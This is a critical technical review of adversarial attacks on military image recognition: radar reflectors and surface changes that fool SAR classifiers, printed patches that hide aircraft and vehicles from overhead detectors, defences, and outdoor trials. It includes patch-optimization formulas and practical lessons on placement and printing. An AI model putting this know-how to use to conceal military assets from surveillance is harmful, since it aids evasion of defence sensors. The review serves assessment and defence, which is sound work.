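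MSTAR's resolution is about 0.3 m, so misplacing a reflector by that much moves its bright spot by roughly the spot's own width. When Peng's group shifted scatterers after optimizing them, the success rate dropped, and it dropped faster for shifts toward or away from the radar than for sideways shifts. They found that performance was stable only within "a relatively narrow range" of parameter changes. Much smaller errors matter when a reflector shares a resolution cell with part of the vehicle. Moving the reflector 8 mm toward the radar, a quarter of a wavelength, shortens the round trip by half a wavelength and reverses the phase of its echo. The combined amplitude of the two echoes could then drop, for example, from 1.5 to 0.5.

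### SAIPAS: reflectors that must work from any direction

Lemeire's group designed SAIPAS (2025, later revised) for an attacker who doesn't know where the radar will be. The attacker still knows the classifier and the radar's technical specifications, and only wants the label to be wrong. Instead of solving the problem for one image, the algorithm looks for a single arrangement that does well on average over many views:

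max over Θ of (1/*N*) · Σ *L*(*f*(*O*(scene, view *n*) + *O*(reflectors Θ, view *n*)), *y*).

*O* stands for the whole imaging process, and *N* is now the number of views. For each view, the simulation forms a radar image of the reflectors with MSTAR's radar settings and adds it to the measured MSTAR image from that direction. This is possible because MSTAR has images of each vehicle from all around. The group optimized on views about 10 degrees apart and tested on the remaining images.

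| Simulated condition, AConvNet as victim | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, direction unknown | 69.1% |
| Three reflectors, direction unknown | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors, direction unknown | 82.2% |
| Four reflectors, random arrangement | 7.4% |
| Four reflectors, optimized on views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| One reflector, direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

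Knowing the direction helps the attacker a lot, since one reflector did better with that knowledge than eight did without it. The comparison overstates the advantage, though, because Lemeire's group scored the 99.2% attack on the same image they had optimized it for. They say only this setting matches the assumptions of earlier physical-style attacks on radar, which all worked from a known direction. An assessor who finds a rate above 90% in this literature should first check for that assumption.

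Unlike SMGAA, SAIPAS has a control, the random arrangement. Subtracting its success rate leaves a net success rate of 61.7 percentage points. This figure is probably too high, because the random reflectors apparently could land anywhere in the scene and tilt at any elevation. Many would have stood on distant grass or pointed well above or below the radar. In the one optimized arrangement the group publishes, all four reflectors are within a few metres of the vehicle's centre. A stricter control would use reflectors at unoptimized points on or beside the vehicle, with the same tilt.

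The control's weak effect is some evidence that attacks on MSTAR classifiers don't succeed just by disturbing the grass. If disturbing the grass were the main mechanism, random bright objects should have done more damage than 7.4%. SMGAA's poor results from starting points on the surrounding ground suggest the same thing.

The 69.1% also depends on how well the computer searches for an arrangement. With equal numbers of trials, four search methods reached between 35.0% and 63.6%, and the group then tuned the best of them. They don't report how much the results vary between runs. A better search might find a stronger arrangement, so this kind of attack could exceed 69.1%. For this particular method, though, the figure is a high estimate because it comes from the best of the settings they tried.

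Arrangements prepared on AConvNet worked better against AlexNet than against AConvNet itself, but those prepared on the other networks were less effective when transferred. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool whichever surrogate was used, and it was also the hardest for SMGAA to fool. Some of the attacked images came from AConvNet's own training set.

Several simplifications limit what the simulation can say about real reflectors:

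- MSTAR records brightness on a relative scale. Lemeire's group had to choose how bright a reflector would look, and set its peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest points. A real reflector of the same size could be brighter or dimmer.
- The simulated radar can see reflectors that the vehicle would block, which probably makes the attack look better than it is.
- The algorithm gives each reflector a position on a flat map, with no height. A radar 15 degrees above the horizon would see an object on top of a two-metre vehicle about half a metre too close, which is more than one resolution cell. The direction of that error changes with the radar's position.
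- The algorithm doesn't know what is on the vehicle. A chosen position may obstruct a moving part or an optical sensor, and if the vehicle moves relative to reflectors on the ground, someone has to realign them.

Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Together, the problems mean that the 69.1% figure measures the classifier's weakness and is only a rough guide to what an adversary could achieve.

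### Changing the vehicle's surface instead

Reflectors add echoes, but an adversary can also try to weaken the vehicle's own. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, simulated this by changing how strongly each small piece of a vehicle's surface reflects. They blended the reflectivity *R* of each piece toward that of the ground:

*R*′ = (1 − *b*) · *R*(vehicle) + *b* · *R*(ground).

The algorithm searched for the values of *b* that most reduced the classifier's performance. It used RaySAR, an open-source program that traces radar rays around a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. Because RaySAR provides no gradient, the group changed the parameters slightly, simulated the images again, and estimated the gradient from the difference in loss. RaySAR improves on added scatterers by accounting for repeated bounces and for parts of the vehicle that block others.

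The results differed between vehicles. Against the ResNet50 network, the attack misled the classifier on all 36 test views of a scout car and 30 of 36 views of a T-72 tank, but on only seven views of an anti-aircraft gun and none of a BTR-60 troop carrier. The average success rate across the six vehicle types was about 64%. Random changes in reflectivity succeeded four times on one vehicle and never on the other five.

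Direction and network type also mattered. On the T-72, the average success rate over ten networks was 84.17% in the best 60-degree sector and 48.00% in the worst. The attack succeeded 58% to 100% of the time against the eight convolutional networks, the kind used in the other studies here, but only 17% and 31% of the time against the two transformers, a newer design. A single success rate for this attack would therefore depend heavily on the choice of vehicles, directions and networks.

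Every image in Cui and colleagues' study is simulated, including those that trained the classifiers, although the group calls its examples "real physics". The classifiers scored 100% on unattacked images, which suggests the test was easy. The group names no material with the reflectivities that the algorithm selected. The attack makes the vehicle look more like the ground, so it may work partly by ordinary concealment. The group didn't compare it with a uniform reduction in reflectivity of the same average size, which would have shown how much the optimization adds.

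A more ambitious idea is to use metasurfaces, thin engineered surfaces that can change how they reflect a radar wave, in some designs by electronic switching. By varying the phase of the echo, such a surface could make the radar's processing put energy where there is no object. Lemeire's group describes two simulated attacks of this type, by Xia and colleagues (2023) and Xie and colleagues (2024). Unlike a corner reflector, the surface has to respond to the radar's signal as it arrives. Lemeire and colleagues consider the technology still immature, and they also doubt proposals for radar "stickers" whose inventors leave the physical properties unclear.

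### Defences and their cost

The best-documented defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Peng's group trained three versions of AConvNet, one normally, one on images with added scatterers and one on images with PGD pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of images each version still classified correctly.

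| Attack on AConvNet | Normal training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD pixel changes | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point and more than doubled the share of correct answers under attack. That makes it worthwhile, but the defended network still got more than half the images wrong when the attacker added three scatterers. It also became more vulnerable to pixel changes. Training on pixel changes, in turn, barely helped against scatterers.

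The loss against pixel changes probably matters little for a sensor in the field, since few adversaries can edit its images. But it means that a vendor's claim of "adversarially trained" is uninformative until the vendor says which attack was used. Peng's group tested this defence on one network and one dataset, against the same kind of scatterer used in training. They report no results for corner reflectors optimized over many directions or for changes to the vehicle's surface.

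Goodwin's group had tried something similar in 2018 on simulated radar images of cones, cylinders and two other simple shapes. They trained a network on perturbed radar signals and measured robustness as the average size, relative to the image, of the smallest pixel change that altered the label. Robustness rose from 0.0201 to 0.0213, while accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. The stated uncertainty in each robustness score is 0.0011, about as large as the gain. Their best method, which also taught the network to treat similar targets alike, reached 0.0224 with 88.9% accuracy, but with an uncertainty of 0.0026. The improvement is slight at most, and the test measured resistance to pixel changes although the network had been trained on changes to the signal.

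Filtering works well against most pixel attacks, but the SMGAA results show that it works much less well against simulated scatterers. A filter that removed strong, compact echoes would also remove much of the vehicle.

### The missing measurement

Lemeire's group states broadly that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system, and more narrowly that the literature contains no validated flight demonstration of a complete attack. A test in a radio-quiet chamber, on a turntable or with a small radar on a drone could disprove the first claim without disproving the second.

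The attack studies described here are consistent with the broader claim but support it only weakly, because researchers who propose simulated attacks are not a fair sample of everyone who might have run a trial. Peng's group listed real-world validation as future work in 2022, Ye's group simulated its scatterers, and Cui's group simulated the vehicles as well. Lemeire and colleagues are specialists, but their reading of the open literature can't cover classified trials and could have missed recent or obscure work. Newer measurements, particularly with metasurfaces, are worth looking for before making a decision that depends on the claim.

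Parts of the chain rest on measurement. MSTAR's vehicle images came from a real airborne radar, and the reflector model in SAIPAS builds on work by Polycarpou and colleagues (1995), whose predictions agreed closely with measured echoes. But SMGAA, OTSA and SAIPAS all lack a measured radar image that contains the vehicle and the added objects together. Such an image would include the blocked views and the extra bounces between reflector and hull, and would show whether the reflector is as bright as simulated. Some of those effects would weaken an attack, but the extra bounces could weaken or strengthen it, since they may put bright spots where the attacker did not plan them.

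## Patches pasted into overhead images of aircraft and vehicles

Visible-light sensors are easier to target than radar because a printed sheet can show almost any pattern of colour and brightness. Most researchers have tested such patterns by pasting them into existing aerial or satellite images. The detector misses most of the targets in the strongest results, but in the strictest simulations, where one printable patch has to work on many vehicles, it misses hardly more vehicles than it would with an ordinary decal on each roof.

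### How an attacker optimizes a patch

Most overhead patches build on a method that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 for hiding people from surveillance cameras. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to aircraft seen from above. The attacker starts with a random pattern, pastes it onto every target in a batch of training images and runs the detector on them. The attacker then follows the gradient, as in the pixel attacks on radar images, but changes only the patch, and repeats this with the next batch.

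The attacker is minimizing a loss with three parts:

*L*(*P*) = E[*s*max(*x* ⊕ *t*(*P*))] + α · NPS(*P*) + β · TV(*P*).

*P* is the patch, *x* is a training image and *t* is a random transformation. The expression *x* ⊕ *t*(*P*) is the image with the transformed patch pasted onto its targets. E is the average over images and transformations, and α and β weight the two penalties.

The detection term, *s*max, is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. It is the only part of the loss that trains the patch to fool the detector. Some attackers instead lower the score for the object's correct type, so that the detector still finds a car but calls it a truck.

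Averaging over transformations is meant to keep a patch effective when the view or the light changes. Adhikari's group scaled the patch, rotated it through a full circle, added noise and varied its contrast. The finished patches consisted mostly of circular patterns because aircraft can point in any direction.

A patch made to work across many images is weaker in any one of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured this difference on 24 rendered frames, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Patches fitted to individual frames succeeded every time, while a single patch for all vehicles succeeded 58.3% of the time. The fitted patches erased 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, compared with 6.5% for the general one. They call the fitted patches an upper bound and not an attack, since nobody can print a new patch for each frame.

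The non-printability score, NPS, is meant to preserve the patch's colours in printing. In its usual form, it adds up how far each pixel *p* is from the nearest colour *c* on a list of printable colours:

NPS(*P*) = Σ min over *c* of |*p* − *c*|.

Total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(*P*) = Σ √((*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A high value means a grainy pattern, which a printer or a distant camera would blur into a uniform colour. Penalizing it favours larger areas of colour, which are more likely to survive. Woo and Lee set the weights at 0.01 for printability and 2.5 for smoothness.

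The printability penalty depends on its list of printable colours, and most researchers use a generic list. When Shrestha's group printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the results were about 46% less saturated than the colours requested. The particular colours available also mattered, as three random palettes with the same number of inks and similar lightness and saturation gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against one segmentation model. A patch designed for one printer may therefore do much better or worse than the same attack designed for another.

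### Hiding aircraft from one detector

Adhikari and colleagues used DOTA, a public dataset of about 2,800 images from satellites and Google Earth. They cut the images into tiles, optimized patches on 2,200 tiles containing aircraft and tested them on another 850. They attacked YOLOv2, an early detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass. They counted an aircraft only if YOLOv2 had found it without a patch, so average precision (AP) without patches was 100% by construction.

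Patch sizes were given as a share of the width and height of the box around the aircraft. Each optimized patch had a random-noise control of the same size.

| Patch size and position | AP with noise | AP with optimized patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × 0.2, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 points |
| 0.1 × 0.1, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 points |
| 0.2 × 0.2, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 points |

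The large patch was the most effective, but half its effect came from covering the aircraft with anything. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, because a noise patch of the same size barely affected the detector. A less colourful version of the small patch was much weaker, and two smaller patches were no better than one.

The patch also lost much of its effect at a size it wasn't optimized for. When the group shrank the large pattern to the small size, the pattern lowered AP by only 23.6 points more than noise did. An adversary who prints one patch for several aircraft types would probably lose some effectiveness for the same reason.

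These patches were added to the images digitally. The group expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but had not tried one. Fitting it to an aircraft could be difficult. In a bounding box 20 m on a side, the large patch would be a 4 m square, wider than many fuselages. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets From Computer Vision*, object that some of these patches extended past the edge of the aircraft, where there is nothing to attach them to.

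### Patches that give themselves away

A colourful patch on a vehicle's roof may be easier to detect than the vehicle itself. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested this on VisDrone, a set of drone images taken from widely varying heights and angles. He optimized 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans from one detector, then trained a second detector to find the patches. He scored both detectors with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

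Patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, while the patch detector scored 0.68. Van Etten found that patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they hid, but that figure apparently comes from comparing 0.68 with the score for vehicles without patches. The gap between the patch score and the score for patched vehicles is much larger. Van Etten did not test noise patches of the same size, so the drop in the vehicle detector's score includes any effect of simply covering the vehicles.

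Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find. When Van Etten counted a vehicle as exposed if either the vehicle detector or the patch detector did well, most patches gave no benefit. The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, on which the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also reduced the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25, the lowest for any patch.

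Those two exceptions matter because the patch detector had trained on only ten of the 24 patches. It averaged about 0.75 on those ten and 0.64 on the other 14. Van Etten suggests that the black-and-white patches escaped detection because the training patches were in colour. That explanation may be incomplete, since two of the training patches have "gray" in their names and the detector found both easily. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten describes an earlier test in which the patch detector achieved an F1 of 0.999 on ten published patches pasted into satellite images. But it had trained on the same ten, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would detect new designs.

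A defender can run a patch detector alongside the ordinary object detector. An alert is useful because it suggests that someone is trying to hide something, but false alarms are a practical problem. Van Etten pasted patches throughout his test images, whereas almost every image from a sensor in service would contain none. Even a low false-alarm rate could then produce many more false alerts than real ones, and the F1 score from a test set full of patches isn't enough to estimate how many.

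An attacker could respond with a pattern unlike any in the defender's training set. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a study of patch defences in general, identifies unfamiliar patches as a common weakness. An attacker who knows about the patch detector could also optimize against both detectors at once. *ARMOR* (2026), on defending aerial car detectors, treats this as a separate, harder test than an attack by someone unaware of the defence. Van Etten made his patches without reference to the patch detector, so they were the easier test. An assessor should therefore ask which kind of attacker a vendor's patch detector was tested against.

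### The price of blending in

Wise and Plested tried to make patches that people would overlook. They alternated between updating the patch to fool the detector and updating it to bring its colours closer to the part of the image it covered. They measured the colour difference on a scale designed to approximate human vision.

The final patches lowered mean average precision from 99.99 to 6.71, compared with 68.64 for a plain white patch. Conspicuous patches made by an existing method did about as well, at 7.27, but their colour difference was 4,347, against 2,855 for the new ones. Better concealment made the patches less effective, however. In tests that varied the balance between the two updates, giving more weight to concealment reduced the colour difference from 2,635 to 1,809 and then to 854, but average precision rose from 10.88 to 36.39 and then to 67.56, about the same as with the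 white patch.

The experiment was also small, and it used five ordinary photographs of aircraft, on the ground and in flight, rather than overhead images. The researchers fitted a separate patch to each photograph and scored it on that same photograph, using a single detector, Faster R-CNN. They didn't test whether people noticed the patches. A patch that matches a grey wing under cloud might stand out in sunlight or when the aircraft turns.

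### Painting or reshaping the whole vehicle

A patch covers a small area, but an adversary could also repaint the vehicle or change its shape. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), including a US Army researcher, simulated both and measured how well the attacks still worked as they added practical restrictions. They used three-dimensional car models against three detectors, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. They optimized the attacks with one renderer and tested them further with a second, more realistic one. Their success rate subtracts vehicles that the detector finds only after the change, so it is slightly stricter than the usual one.

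| Change to the vehicle | Success, first renderer | Success, realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Pattern in blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Unrestricted pattern, windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks, clear windows, a few optimized colours | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| Blocks, clear windows, five preset colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five preset colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
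| Reshaped body, original paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Reshaped body, blocks in five preset colours | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Using coarse blocks weakened the attack only slightly, probably because each image pixel covered 12.5 cm of ground and finer detail would barely have shown. Leaving the windows clear weakened it much more. Limiting the pattern to five preset colours nearly defeated the attack in the first renderer but not in the second, so a ranking of designs from one simulation may not hold in another.

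The team took the five colours from the ground in the background images. A random pattern in those colours hid a fifth of the vehicles in the realistic renderer through ordinary camouflage. Subtracting this from 44.6% leaves about 24 percentage points attributable to the optimization, but the random pattern is not an exact control because it also covered the windows.

Reshaping the car's body worked best in the realistic renderer, but the deformation could reach 40% of the car's width, which the researchers consider impractical. Combining reshaping with a pattern in preset colours halved the deformation and kept nearly the same success rate, but could still widen a 1.8 m car by up to about 35 cm.

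All these results come from rendered images. The attacker optimized against all three detectors together, so the results don't show how well the attack works on an unfamiliar detector. The detectors were trained only on synthetic images and reached just 49% to 64% average precision on real photographs. Detectors trained on real photographs, which reached 80% to 96%, might respond differently.

### Recent results on several detectors

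In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent success rates on aircraft. They pasted four plain-coloured squares onto each of 407 aircraft in 100 images from DIOR, a public remote-sensing dataset. Their attacker could submit images and read the detector's boxes and scores, but could not see inside the detector. A search algorithm tried many positions and colours and kept the combinations that lowered the scores most.

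The best-performing version succeeded against 78.9% of aircraft with YOLOv3u, 79.6% with YOLOv5u and 95.1% with Faster R-CNN. Noise patches succeeded against 3% to 11%. These rates include the fewer than 5% of aircraft that the detector missed without any patch. Plain squares in random colours and positions would have been a better control, because noise averages out to grey at a distance and bold colours may not.

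Guo's group tested three architectures but did not test whether a patch made for one works on another. They ran a new search for each detector and fitted the squares to each aircraft in each image. The single-frame test by Shrestha and colleagues, where success was 100%, had the same favourable conditions. An attacker in the field would need the image before the sensor had taken it, as with the pixel attacks on radar, and would also need repeated access to the detector.

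*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) introduced AP-PA, a white-box method that reached 59.0% to 89.4% when Guo's group ran it on the same images. That suggests the high rates don't depend on one search method. Another black-box method reached only 43% to 50%.

Shrestha's group tested a stricter case, in which a single 2 m decal had to work on every vehicle, use a limited set of inks and stay close to an ordinary printed design. They scored it on 2,534 rendered views of three vehicles that they had not used in optimization. The net success rate averaged over those views was at most 2.6 percentage points on any of four detectors (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and YOLOv8n). They had optimized the decal against RetinaNet only, so the other three results test whether it transfers to other detectors.

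Guo's and Shrestha's figures can both be correct. Shrestha's attacker had far less freedom, and the test included views up to 70 degrees from vertical, although the group had optimized the decal for views from almost directly overhead. The study tested only three vehicles, so the effect could be larger on other types. It does show that attacking several architectures doesn't guarantee a high rate, and that a rate near 80% may depend on fitting a patch to each image.

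The two studies used Faster R-CNN (2015) and YOLOv8 (2023), so their results do not show how well the attacks would work on more recent detectors.

#### Patches on the ground around the target

An attacker can also leave the vehicle untouched and change its surroundings, because detectors also use context. Woo and Lee pasted three strips in a U shape around each car, with each strip representing a printed sheet 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide. The strips reduced objectness by 85.5%, more than either of the roof patches described earlier, but lowered mean average precision slightly less, to 7.46. The roof patches did better in outdoor tests.

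More surprisingly, control strips with a random pattern lowered mean average precision to 27.28, about half the clean score, although they covered no part of the car. An adversary might get a good part of the effect by laying almost any busy pattern around a vehicle. However, Woo and Lee tested only YOLOv3, and a detector trained on more cluttered scenes might be less sensitive.

Other researchers have covered the whole background around an aircraft with a patch. *CBA* (2023) follows two rules from earlier work, that patches are stronger when they are larger and when they are closer to the target. This may explain why a single patch beside the aircraft had so little effect in tests by Adhikari's group. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) claims success against several detectors, including some whose internals the attacker did not know. According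 to Woo and Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a background patch that balances effectiveness against area. Area matters because a sheet larger than an aircraft is expensive to lay, and the aircraft loses the protection when it taxis away.

### What pasting leaves out

A pasted patch appears in the image without going through the lighting, optics and processing that produced the rest of it. Several effects are missing as a result:

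- Shadow. An antenna, a hatch or a nearby tree can darken part of a printed sheet. Random contrast changes usually alter the whole patch at once, so they don't prepare it for a shadow across one corner.
- Surface reflection. Glossy paper or vinyl can reflect the sun and wash out the colours. Shrestha's group simulated random gloss and lighting, which is more than most studies do.
- Blur. Haze, the lens and motion soften the whole scene, but a pasted patch may be sharper than the vehicle under it. Yeghiazaryan's group had to blur its rendered cars to match real photographs, and detectors trained on cars that were too sharp or too blurred performed worse on real images.
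- Compression. Video links often discard fine colour detail to save bandwidth. A researcher who pastes a patch into a stored image adds it after this loss, so its colours stay intact.
- Misplacement. Software can centre the patch on every target. A person attaching a sheet by hand will shift or tilt it, and a curved surface will distort it.

Most of these omissions probably make the attack look stronger than it would be outdoors. Shadow and glare could also help the attacker by obscuring part of the vehicle, but they would do the same with a plain sheet of the same material, so they could raise the raw success rate without raising the net one.

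## Printed patches photographed from the air

Outdoor trials expose printed patches to shadow, glare, blur and misplacement, which digitally pasted patches avoid. Few teams have run such trials with full-size vehicles, and their results differ widely. Du and colleagues put printed patches on and around three cars, filmed them from a tall building and a drone, and saw the detector's confidence fall by 25% to 80%. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a jeep in the California desert and found no frame in which a printed patch worked. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a whole car in patterned film, which raised the share of images in which one detector missed it from 4% to 17%.

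| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Di and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m (building) and 60 m (drone) | Mostly 122 m (drone) | Ground level and about two storeys; drone height not given |
| Detector | YOLOv3, retrained on overhead images of cars | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | Six general-purpose detectors |
| Vehicles | Three cars | One jeep | One car |
| Recordings | 5,783 frames with patches, 1,568 without | 22 videos | 394 daytime images, 200 evening images, 26 drone images |
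| Printed control | None | None | None |
| Digital result | Objectness down 71% to 88% | Average precision down from 0.45 to 0.19 or 0.00 (model trained on COWC) | Miss rate up from 28.8% to 59.5% (YOLOv5) |
| Outdoor result | Objectness down 25% to 80% | No frame with a working patch | Miss rate up from 3.9% to 17.0% (YOLOv5) |

The row on controls matters most to an assessor. All three teams recorded the bare vehicle, but none recorded it under a plain or random print of the same size, so readers can't calculate a net success rate for any of these trials.

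### Three cars on a street and in a car park

The trial by Du's group favoured the attacker. The group knew the detector's internals because they had retrained it themselves on COWC, the overhead car dataset. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone, then optimized separate patches for each place, using 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park. To have the same advantage, an adversary would need a copy of the detector and overhead photographs of the place where the vehicles will be.

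Du's group reported the outdoor results as objectness score ratios, in which a lower value means a stronger attack. On the street, roof patches gave ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 over six combinations of car, light and movement. A car that scored 0.90 without a patch would average between 0.18 and 0.31 with one, well below the usual detection threshold of 0.50. In the car park, the ratios were 0.208 for a blue car, 0.509 for a grey one and 0.746 for a white one. The detector would still report the white car if it scored 0.90 without a patch.

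It is hard to say why the patches worked so much less well in the car park. The white car stood still in sunlight in both places, but its ratio was 0.285 on the street and 0.746 in the car park, and the height, the surroundings and the patch had all changed. In the car park, only the blue car was filmed in shade, and its score was visibly lower than the others' even without a patch, so the effects of paint, light and a weaker starting score are hard to separate.

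The 7,351 frames are less evidence than they seem. At 25 frames per second, they amount to just under five minutes of video, and the street footage without patches lasts about 21 seconds. Successive frames aren't independent, so it is better to count the eleven combinations of car, placement, light and movement, which involve three cars in two places. These are enough to show that a printed patch can lower a detector's confidence when a car is filmed from the air, but too few to estimate how often this would happen with other cars.

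### One outdoor trial in two papers

The frame totals and outdoor ratios in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper, which looks like a replication, match those that Du's group published in 2021. The 2026 paper describes filming three cars, coloured grey, white and blue, from about 40 m and 60 m, and reports 5,225 frames from a side street and 2,126 from a car park. Those totals equal the 2021 frame counts with and without patches added together. All eleven outdoor ratios are identical to three decimal places, and Woo and Lee's table of these ratios cites the 2021 paper in its caption.

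An assessor should therefore count one outdoor trial here, although Shrestha and colleagues cite the two papers as separate evidence about physical transfer. The repetition also affects what Woo and Lee can conclude. Their digital scores differ slightly from those of Du's group, so they apparently optimized new patches. If so, the outdoor scores belong to the older patches. The original paper therefore gives a better comparison of digital and outdoor performance.

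In digital tests, Woo and Lee's roof patch reduced objectness by 72.59%, compared with 71.2% in the original study, and their surrounding patch reduced it by 85.51%, compared with 81.4%. These results are decent evidence that the digital effect is repeatable on this detector and this street.

For roof patches outdoors, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 on the street and reached 0.746 in the car park. Woo and Lee's abstract gives the street range as the outdoor range and omits the car park figure.

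### Roof patches and surrounding patches

Du's group tested a printed sheet of about one square metre on the car's roof and, separately, the set of three strips around the car that Woo and Lee later copied in their digital tests. The strips have nearly twice the sheet's printed area.

The strips reduced objectness more than the alternative in digital tests, but less outdoors. The table gives the reductions Du's group measured, with the outdoor ratios converted to percentages. The digital tests used a random pattern as the control.

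| Place and position | Random pattern, digital | Optimized patch, digital | Optimized patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, the roof patch lost almost none of its effect when it was printed and filmed, while the surrounding patch lost at least 24 percentage points. In the car park, the roof patch kept most of its effect on one car and lost much of it on the other two. The digital and printed columns aren't strictly comparable, because the digital figure averages the reduction for each car in the test images, while the outdoor figure compares two averages for a single car. But the differences between rows are too large to be explained by this difference in method.

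The comparison between placements rests on two matched pairs, both with the car parked in sunlight. The grey car's ratio was 0.251 with the roof patch and 0.429 with the strips, and the white car's ratios were 0.285 and 0.748. Du's group didn't try the strips in the car park because the cars there stood too close together.

Woo and Lee offer a reasonable explanation. The strips work by changing the context around the car, so their effect depends on their position relative to it. Software places them exactly, but outdoors a small placement error, a different viewing angle or a partly hidden strip changes how they appear relative to the car. A roof patch is fixed to the car and moves with it. The strips are also only 20 cm wide, so blur could remove more of their pattern than from a broad sheet. Nobody has tested either explanation, although it would be easy to shift the strips by known distances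 in the digital images.

*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* claims strong physical results for patterns placed around the target and describes its attack as the first of its kind. But Du's group had already printed and filmed a surrounding pattern by 2021, with the mixed results above. An assessor considering a claim about background patches should ask how precisely the team placed them and whether anyone moved them afterwards.

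### How much a random patch explains

Woo and Lee included random patterns in their digital tests for all three placements, the third being a pair of strips along the sides of the car. This makes it possible to work out how much of the damage needed no optimization. From a clean mAP of 56.22, the random roof patch accounts for

(56.22 − 20.01) ÷ (56.22 − 5.98) = 36.21 ÷ 50.24 ≈ 72%

of the fall. The optimization added the remaining 14 points.

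| Position of the patch | mAP, random | mAP, optimized | Random share of mAP fall | Random share of objectness fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 72% | 40% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.28 | 7.46 | 59% | 24% |
| Two strips at the sides | 39.65 | 10.85 | 37% | 23% |

Subtracting the control reverses the ranking. The roof patch caused the largest total fall in mAP but gained the least from optimization, while the two side strips caused the smallest fall and gained the most, almost 29 points. An attacker who only wants the lowest score would choose the roof, but an assessor would learn more from the side strips about whether the detector has a weakness specific to adversarial patterns.

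A random roof patch lowered objectness by 29% on average, which would take a score of 0.90 to 0.64, and that would still count as a detection. Yet the patch cut the detector's mAP by nearly two thirds. Probably some cars lost far more objectness than the average, or the detector added false or badly fitting boxes.

None of this carries over directly to the outdoor trial, because the group printed no random patch, but the digital controls still allow a rough comparison. In the car park, a digitally pasted random pattern lowered objectness by 51%. The printed, optimized patches lowered it by 25% on the white car and 49% on the grey one, so there is no sign that they did more on those cars than a random pattern would have. Nor is there for the strips around the white car, which lowered it by 25%, against 22% for the random pattern. The other eight outdoor results are well above those of the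 digital controls. The street results, where roof patches lowered objectness by 66% to 80% against 29% for the random pattern, are the best available evidence that an optimized pattern can still work when printed and photographed from the air.

A printed control would have required one more sheet of paper per placement and a few more minutes of filming. It would have shown whether paper on a roof does the same harm as random pixels pasted over one in an image, as assumed in the comparison above.

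### The desert trial

Hartnett's group, from the research institute RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested whether such attacks still work in harder conditions. A drone followed a jeep around a property in the Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet (122 m), while the jeep raised dust, passed behind trees and reflected strong sunlight. The group fixed printed patches about 1.2 m square to the jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

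The group ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were trained further, one each on satellite images (the xView dataset), the COWC dataset, and drone footage of a military utility vehicle in the California desert. The group deliberately used training data that did not closely match the test site, because they expected many real users to take an existing model, train it lightly and apply it to scenes unlike its training data.

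Their attack also differed from the one Du's group used in that it raises the detector's whole training loss instead of lowering the objectness score. In practice it works mainly as a decoy. The detector reports many false objects on the patch and sometimes misses real ones elsewhere in the image.

In digital tests on the drone footage of the military vehicle, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector was still finding the vehicles, but false boxes had lowered its precision. On COWC images, the larger patch hid cars, lowering recall from 0.62 to 0.01, while an unoptimized patch of the same size lowered it to 0.38.

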